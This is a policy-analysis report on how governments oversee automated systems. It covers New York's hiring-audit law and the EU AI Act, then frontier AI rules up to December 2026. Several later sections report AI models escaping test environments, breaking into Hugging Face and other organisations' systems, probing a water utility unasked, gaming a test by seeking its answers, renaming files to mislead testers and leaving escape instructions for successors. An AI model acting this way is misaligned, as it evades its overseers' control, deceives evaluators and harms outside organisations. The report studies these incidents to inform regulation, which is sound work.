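Pymetrics, a New York company that sold hiring tests, lobbied for the law, and its rival HireVue welcomed it. O'Brien (2021), in *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools*, points out that the bill favoured firms like Pymetrics that already published fairness audits. In HR Brew's *NYC passes new legislation targeting bias in automated hiring software* (2021), one supporter said that auditing should start before bad practices became the norm. Critics feared that an easy audit would give risky products a "fig leaf". Large employers later turned against the law, and in November 2022 their lobby group asked the law's supporters to help remove the audit requirement because no accepted standard for such an audit existed. The effort failed, but the city postponed the law's start from January to July 2023.

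The New York law requires an independent auditor to compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. Dividing the women's rate of 40% by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio of 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and keep using the tool.

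The ratio can also mislead. Suppose another 20 applicants, all women whom the tool rejected, left the question about sex blank. The women's true selection rate would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the ratio would be 0.67. For tools that give scores, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median. If 50 men and 50 women do, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, women have a ninth of the men's chance of an interview.

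Employers decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

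*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the first large test. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each site. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit. The others may have broken the law, used no tool that it covers, or decided that it didn't cover theirs. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The title refers to this uncertainty, which keeps outsiders from counting the employers that don't comply.

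The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet people who worked for audit firms said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad audit may make financial sense for an employer, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and the audit could help a rejected applicant win more than that in a discrimination case.

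A wider search by Gerchick and colleagues had found more audits, 116 by November 2024, but they covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit at the same web address, so the older results disappeared.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible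 violations among the same companies. One test caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations proactively, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that many employers were breaking the law, though such evidence would be hard to get without looking. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained money, staff and a research division under a new commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions a priority. Enforcement may therefore improve.

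### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. The Act extends a method the European Union already used for toys, lifts and medical devices, in which a manufacturer shows that a product meets safety requirements before selling it. The Commission also wanted to prevent member states from adopting differing national laws. Campaigners used the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to argue for stronger duties on public bodies, and the final text requires those bodies to assess the effect on people's rights before they use most high-risk systems.

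A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it serves one of a list of sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and deciding who gets welfare benefits. Its provider must:

- manage its risks throughout its life and check the quality of its training data
- keep technical documents and automatic logs
- design it so that people can supervise it effectively
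- enter most systems with sensitive purposes in an EU database, which is compulsory, unlike the Dutch algorithm register
- report serious incidents to the authorities

For most of the sensitive purposes, the provider checks its own compliance. Authorities can later demand documents, training data and in some cases source code, and can order a system off the market. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies.

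The Dutch tax office's risk model would probably have counted as high-risk, since staff had trained it on past cases. Robodebt probably would not have, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people.

None of these duties has yet been applied to a real case. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the sensitive purposes and August 2027 for products. In July 2026 an amendment, which also banned "nudification" apps, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and some governments had not appointed their supervisors. It is reasonable not to fine a company for missing a standard that doesn't exist, but the delay also means that more systems will be exempt, because those already on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt until somebody changes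 their design significantly. The Act can't count as advance oversight of welfare risk models, because the Dutch failure came years before the duties apply.

### What each overseer could do

| Control | Power to refuse | Access to the system | Who pays | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | Yes, for research it funded | Researchers' written plans | Research budgets | Loss of grants |
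| California permits | Yes; can also suspend or restrict | Company reports and video | State agency and permit fees | Loss of the permit |
| Surveillance ordinances (Oakland) | Yes, by council vote | Police departments' reports | City; commissioners are volunteers | Lawsuits by residents |
| Canada's directive | Only at the highest risk level | Government may test private software it uses | Each department | No fines |
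| Local Law 144 | None over a biased tool once audited | Left to auditor and employer | Employer pays its auditor | Up to $1,500 a day per violation |
| EU AI Act, from 2027 | Mostly after sale, by ordering withdrawal | Documents, data, sometimes code | National budgets | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The power to refuse permission seems to have mattered more than the size of the penalty. The California DMV did not fine Cruise when it suspended the permits, but the company could not carry passengers without them. Cruise also had to convince the DMV that it had fixed the problem, whereas in New York the department must prove that an employer broke the law.

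California had an advantage that other overseers lack, however, because driverless cars operate in public. A motorist filmed the Waymo car that tried to pass the highway patrol, whereas a rejected job applicant doesn't see hiring software at work. If New York had required permits for that software, its officials would still have needed access to the companies to learn how they used it. Without access or staff, a permit office might have approved almost everything.

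Most of the overseers in the table depended on the operator's account. Canada's directive gives the government a right to examine proprietary software, but the questionnaire relies on the department's answers. Oakland's volunteers read what the police send them. An overseer without the money for more than a few staff has little choice but to accept the paperwork.

### How they passed without a disaster

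The controls with the clearest power to refuse arose where the operator needed something from the government. Biologists needed grants, police needed equipment budgets, and driverless-car companies needed the right to use public roads without a driver. A government can attach conditions to money or permission without first proving that anyone has been hurt. This approach doesn't work for software that a company can already run on its own premises with its own money.

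Extending an existing duty is easier to defend politically, because few people will argue that a computer should be exempt from a rule that binds officials or manufacturers. Canada and the EU both took this approach. But the old rule may not cover the new problem. Product-safety law suits a machine that is finished when it leaves the factory, whereas an employer can change overnight how much weight it gives to a hiring score.

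Scandals involving other systems make it harder to say that these controls came before any failure. Snowden's revelations helped Oakland's campaigners, and the Dutch scandal helped those who wanted a stronger AI Act. In both cases people still had to persuade politicians that something similar could happen with a different system, which most warnings in the earlier cases failed to do. The scandals also influenced what people asked for. Oakland's law concentrates on what police collect and who sees it, and would do less about an error in a program's arithmetic.

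Companies that want legitimacy can get a law passed quickly, as Google did in California and Pymetrics did in New York. Google accepted an agency that could later revoke its permit because it wanted legal certainty that only the state could give. Employers in New York were already using hiring software without needing permission, so the city could offer them little except the appearance of fairness. The law it passed required little more than that appearance.

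## How have governments responded to frontier AI so far?

Frontier AI companies train and run their models on their own computers, so a government has no research grant or road permit to withhold from them. Until July 2026, no frontier model had escaped its developer's control in a way that most politicians noticed, but several governments had already made rules for these models. The years since 2023 are a useful test of whether oversight follows visible failure because nobody knows the outcome yet, so hindsight is less likely to have biased the choice of evidence.

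### Rules made before an accident

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Britain set up a £100 million taskforce that spring. In November, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, it turned the taskforce into what is now the AI Security Institute. The institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, often before release. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it has no legal power to demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

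The United States briefly had a stronger rule. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies training the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. He relied on a 1950 law about defence production and didn't need a vote in Congress. President Donald Trump cancelled the order, also without a vote, on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden issued it.

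The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents since August 2025. The EU has postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems.

California enacted a frontier AI law on its second attempt. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors and build in a way to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Drawing on earlier scandals, including tobacco companies' concealment of their own research, they recommended more openness. Newsom signed SB 53, which follows that approach, in September 2025.

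SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger

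The law also protects employees who report dangers, and fines can reach $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a response to an "evidence dilemma," in which rules made too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. The law therefore lets companies choose their own safety practices but makes them disclose enough for officials to check them.

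New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. From 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and more for later ones.

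Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state requires this, and Newsom had vetoed an audit requirement in California. The Illinois legislature passed the bill before the Hugging Face breach, and the Illinois governor signed it in July 2026.

No AI accident drove any of these three laws. Safety campaigners and a few persistent legislators were mainly responsible for them, as each new model made their warnings easier to believe. States also learned from each other, and Congress learned from the states. IAPP's *A View from DC* suggests that it was no coincidence that a federal draft of June 2026 came so soon after the Illinois vote, and notes that the draft built on the Illinois audits. This was advance oversight, but it was fairly light, since none of the three laws requires a company to get approval before releasing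 a model.

### Attacks that drew little response

The newsletter Digital Spirits, in *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, lists several events before July 2026 that might have alarmed governments but mostly didn't:

- In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that hackers had used its coding tool to spy on 30 organisations. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, but the tool did 80–90% of the work without direct human control, according to CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*.
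- Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities, and stole hundreds of millions of records. Investigators later found that Claude had also looked for a way into the control systems of a city water utility, which nobody had asked it to do.
- In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had got out of a test environment and posted on public websites without instruction. The account was deep inside a 244-page document.
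- On 1 July 2026 the security firm Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware attacker run by AI from start to finish.

Congress held a hearing after the first of these cases, but legislators also had to cover quantum and cloud computing in that session. Digital Spirits attributes much of the silence to how the cases were presented, because small security firms reported some of the worst ones and the AI companies didn't emphasize them.

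A more charitable explanation is that people chose the targets in the Chinese and Mexican attacks, so officials could reasonably see them as ordinary crime or espionage with a better tool. That explanation doesn't fit the Mythos escape, which closely resembled what happened in July but hurt nobody. Officials had little reason to read far enough into the document to find it.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a security test. The incident drew no response at the time because nobody knew about it. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering records for an outside evaluator.

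### A reaction to what a model could do

Mythos Preview got Washington's attention for its skill at hacking, not for its escape. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA voiced grave concern and that financial regulators worried about attacks on banks.

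In early June, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It directed federal agencies to protect their networks against AI-powered attacks and to set up a classified process for testing the cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models. It also invited companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The order ruled out "a mandatory government licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

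The administration acted after a demonstration, but had not acted after the earlier theft of hundreds of millions of Mexican records. One likely reason is that Mythos threatened American banks and agencies, whose leaders can reach the White House much more easily than Mexican taxpayers can.

The government soon intervened more than the order had implied. That month Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos. The Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. The department lifted the controls about two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.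 OpenAI also said the government had asked it to hold back the first release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model.

Officials deny that this amounts to licensing, but in practice they took a product off the market for two weeks without a new law and before any known disaster. Already having the power helped, as it did for California's vehicle department. Export law is awkward for this purpose because it governs who may receive a technology, not how safe the technology is.

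### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that a group of its own models had carried out the attack.

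OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability. The models were supposed to stay cut off from the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but no evidence that the models tampered with anything the public uses.

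OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its 26 August review, says that in late May a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how important this was. They fixed the problems they could see, the tests resumed, and within a week the models were inside Hugging Face's systems. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake after its smaller trading loss in 2011.

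The review calls the breach a "warning shot". Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report the same day, under the restrictions on access and publication described earlier. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

Other developers then found similar cases:

- On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. It urged other laboratories to check their own records.
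- On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.
- On 6 August Meta revealed a case, and Google confirmed in September that its models had entered real companies' systems too.
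- On 9 September Anthropic disclosed the January case. Its first search had covered about 141,000 test records. A wider one, of 481 million, found nothing more, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

Nobody outside these companies could have discovered most of this alone. The disclosures came because one victim went public and a competitor then looked through its own files. The companies that checked deserve credit, but the disclosures also suggest that such cases had gone unnoticed for at least half a year.

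California's law had been in force for more than six months, yet the breach fell outside its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The legislators had anticipated this kind of event but set the threshold for harm too high to learn of this one. Singer and colleagues, writing a year after the law passed, say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

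### Bills from before the breach

The first response in Congress came within two days. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or restrict a model in an emergency, including a loss of control. Fines could reach $2 million a day for a company without a working switch and $20 million a day for one that ignored a shutdown order.

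The broader FRONTIER Act appeared the same day. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, cited the breach. But the bill came from the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, six weeks before anyone outside the two companies knew of the incident. As often happens, the failure helped advance a proposal that was already written.

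The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two main tiers. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to let organisations licensed by the Commerce Department assess whether its framework was good enough. The yearly audit would check only whether the company followed the framework.

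Assessors have a reason to be strict because they would lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless they had pointed out the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. New York City's hiring-software auditors, by contrast, risk little by being lenient.

The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. Its definition includes "loss of control" of a model even if no one is injured, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have counted. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could argue that a test that got out of hand didn't qualify.

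One weakness of the bill is that it could fall behind the technology. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, as they often have before, Congress would have to change the law to cover it. Companies would also have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits, so even if the bill had become law the day it was introduced, neither would have been required until July 2027.

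On 3 August the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day 15 Republican state attorneys general called the breach "unprecedented and alarming" and told the company to preserve all relevant data. Their letter matters more legally because attorneys general can sue.

### September in Congress

In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the risk that the companies' products could threaten humanity. That month OpenAI, which had published its own proposal for a federal framework on 2 June, called for binding rules. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal testing programme. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they wrote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks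 rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

They had introduced their bill in September 2025, before the Chinese spying campaign became public. It would bar companies from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in tests run by the Department of Energy, which makes it one of the few federal proposals that resemble a permit requirement.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House then left for a six-week recess that lasted until after the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that it would do nothing on AI before then.

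### Who would overrule the states?

Supporters of federal rules also disagree with each other, mainly about state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft could have overridden the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors still want a single national standard, which is a reasonable request for a company with one model and customers in all fifty states.

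Trade unions, civil-liberties lawyers and AI safety groups opposed the draft's override of state AI laws. So did a commission of House Democrats that Lieu helps to lead. Its *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) said that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Their concern is understandable, because only the state laws exist so far. Earlier attempts to stop states from regulating AI offered little to replace their laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

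In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. It would let the government stop a release only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under current law.

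The main rival to the FRONTIER Act came on 19 November, when Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. But Jacobs describes the federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is a Republican, so the dispute over state laws doesn't split strictly along party lines. The three members were still seeking expert advice on the bill's text.

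### The case against binding federal rules

Trump argues that AI and data centres will be the greatest engine of economic development in history, and that China does not intend to hold back its own industry. He has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "HOAX". Johnson takes the milder position that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. On this view, the worst outcome is for the United States to slow down while China doesn't.

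David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, objects to complicated safety rules on behalf of smaller companies. He says the leading laboratories want such rules because only they could afford to comply, and he has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that after the attack on his company, his staff couldn't use the leading American models to analyse it because the models' safeguards blocked requests that looked like hacking. They instead used a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines. Delangue concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions.

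Delangue's argument is the strongest of these because it comes from a real emergency, but it counts against rules that would restrict open models, not against audits of how a laboratory contains its own tests. Sacks's concern is plausible in general, since incumbents often benefit from regulation, but the FRONTIER Act would exempt a company until it had spent $1 billion. If his theory is right, it is also odd that Anthropic drafted something lighter than the bill already before Congress, though a large company might still want a weak national law that removed stricter state ones.

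The argument about China is harder to assess. A safety audit costs little compared with building a frontier model, so it might not slow anyone much, but a power to delay releases could. The Trump administration used such a power in June, so it and the bills' supporters disagree partly about whether to put that power into law, with limits and a right to appeal, or keep it informal.

### Britain's proposed compact

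Britain has relied on voluntary testing for three years. In September a parliamentary committee called for a law, but on 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published a different plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He will use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

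Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated these principles should come before a British AI bill. Starting abroad makes some sense because frontier models cross borders and Britain develops few of them. But an international agreement might take years, and Britain already has an expert institute that could enforce a domestic law. No other government has signed the proposed compact so far.

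### A ban on "nudification" apps

Europe acted much faster on a narrower harm. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, many of which appeared publicly on the social network X. The EU banned AI systems made for this purpose, along with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission announced that the ban began to apply on 2 December.

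That took about eleven months, less than any of the new rules for power grids, airliners or automated cars. The harm was obvious, few people would defend it, and nobody had to reconstruct what the software had done. The EU was also already amending the AI Act to delay other parts of it, so supporters of a ban could add it to those amendments. In May 2025, the US Congress had also passed a law requiring platforms to remove intimate images, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a victim's request. Neither law addresses a model that escapes from a test.

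### What is law in December 2026

| Measure | What prompted it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US order on sharing safety tests (2023) | New abilities and expert warnings | Cancelled in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Advocacy and an expert report | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Advocacy | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Advocacy and other states' laws | Signed; takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
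| US order on AI and security (June 2026) | Alarm over Mythos | In force; companies' participation is voluntary |
| EU ban on nudification apps | The Grok scandal | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft from before the breach | Introduced in the House; not law |
| Kill-switch bill | Introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure | Introduced in the House; not law |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Advocacy in 2025 | Introduced in the Senate; not law |
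| SAFE AI Act | Incidents of 2026 and expert warnings | Outline only |

California's law came just over three years after ChatGPT's release, whereas crash reports for automated cars and binding rules for the power grid's control systems took 12 years. If the July 2026 breach is the first visible failure of a frontier model, then in California, at least, oversight came before the failure.

At the federal level, the breach has led to letters, bills and briefings but no statute. But less than five months have passed, and Congress took almost two years to act after the 2003 blackout, although a proposal was ready beforehand in that case too. The lack of a statute so far is therefore weak evidence that Congress will not act.

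## What does the record predict for the oversight of advanced AI?

The older cases are a better guide to what Congress will do than the few months since the Hugging Face breach. They support five predictions that are specific enough to test. The percentages are rough judgements because the sample is too small to calculate them.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The first US federal statute that binds frontier developers will mainly target cyberattacks and escapes from testing, the harms last seen | 70% | Its main restrictions concern a harm that has not yet happened |
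| That statute will require published safety frameworks and incident reports, as state laws already did in July 2026 | 85% | It leaves out either duty |
| No such statute's main duties will apply before 21 July 2028, two years after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach | 65% | They apply earlier |
| Developers will have to report escapes to the federal government before they have to report how many users show signs of psychological harm | 80% | The duties arrive in the opposite order |
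| At most three of the next ten AI incidents that make national news in the US will lead to a new binding rule within two years | 80% | Four or more do |

The kill-switch bill described in Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) is an example of legislators targeting the most recent visible harm. But Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people. Nobody has seen harm from superintelligence, so the prediction would fail if their ban became the first federal law.

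Congress already has many drafts to borrow from. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the federal draft of June 2026 reused many provisions from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Because it would be almost impossible for Congress to pass something entirely new, the table names two particular duties.

New rules for the grid, airliners and automated cars took two to four years. The FRONTIER Act would give companies a year to comply, so Congress would have to pass it by July 2027 to refute the prediction. A faster response is possible, since the EU's ban on nudification apps took about eleven months.

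Psychological harm from chatbots resembles the welfare cases. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That doesn't prove the chatbot caused their distress. Each user sees only one conversation, and California's SB 53 has no provision for adding up small harms. The nudification ban shows that governments can respond quickly to a harm that affects many people separately, but in that case every image was plain evidence of what had happened. Grok produced about 6,700 nudified images an hour at its peak.

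### Where the comparison with older systems breaks down

AI changes faster than power grids or aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, describes political institutions as slow and writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a working line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over one two-year period as over the two years before it. A rule adopted three years after a failure may therefore apply to systems very different from the one that failed.

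Most of the older systems caused harm while in public use, but a frontier model can cause harm before its release. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, calls companies' internal use of unreleased models a blind spot, because government testing concentrates on release dates. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggests testing the best model inside each company every quarter. She points out that banks, chemical plants and laboratories that handle dangerous germs already face oversight of their internal work. The largest banks have government examiners working in their offices. Internal use weakens the comparison with cars and airliners, but older industries still offer useful examples of oversight.

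Developers also hold most of the evidence, as Fujitsu did with Horizon, and may not understand it themselves. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to notice its agent's attack, which lasted for days. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures on its premises. That would be an improvement on a company's own account, but the checks would be voluntary and Anthropic could end them.

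No earlier system tried to hide its errors. Horizon's faults stayed in the logs, where anyone with access could find them. Toner describes AI agents that renamed files to mislead testers or hid what they had done. According to Digital Spirits, the state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August cited reports that one of its agents had left later versions of itself instructions on how to escape. A clean record is less reassuring if the system can interfere with the evidence.

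Another difference is that the first major AI failure could be too large to learn from. After each 737 MAX crash, regulators could still ground the remaining aircraft and investigate. They might not get that chance after the release of an engineered virus or the loss of control of an AI system that nobody could shut down. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that institutions can't learn to coordinate from AI disasters as they did in older fields, because the harm could be greater and the time to respond shorter. Experts disagree about how likely such a disaster is. As with the reservoir's groundwater, the possibility of permanent damage strengthens the case for acting early even if the chance is small, but it doesn't make governments more likely to do so.

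### What favours earlier oversight this time

Leading AI companies talk openly about the dangers of their products, whereas Boeing kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the Post Office defended Horizon for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators based inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted the delay. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace development.

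These companies have their own interests, and Anthropic's draft bill was less strict than the one already before Congress. Still, Bawn's work on informants suggests that legislators have more reason to believe a warning from someone who loses something by giving it, and delaying a model costs a company money.

Public concern also helps. Sanders and Hawley, who agree on little else, both want strict rules for AI. But politicians seldom get credit for prevention, and worried senators can still disagree about what to do. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that they split at a September 2026 hearing over whether slowing down would give China the lead.

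Governments can also build on the work of Britain's AI Security Institute, which already tests models, and on laws passed by three American states. But states can copy each other's mistakes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. So New York's law will probably have the same gap that kept the Hugging Face breach from being reportable in California.

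### Will a warning shot change minds?

Many researchers expect that only a harmful incident or a near miss will make costly rules politically possible, according to Mengesha. The hope is that such an event will move officials who won't act on a forecast. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called the July breach "a quintessential warning shot", Common Dreams reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

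Some people who want to halt frontier AI development doubt that any warning shot will do enough. They think it must meet eight conditions. It must be likely to happen, and early enough to leave time for a response. It must also be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a suitable policy must be ready.

AI's role might be hard to prove if somebody used it to start a pandemic, though the pandemic itself would certainly be vivid. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus might show no trace of the software that helped to design it. Governments might also respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. Cyberattacks on power and water systems might increase so gradually that people got used to them, while AI companies sold defences against them. Generals who saw AI win a battle would probably want more of it.

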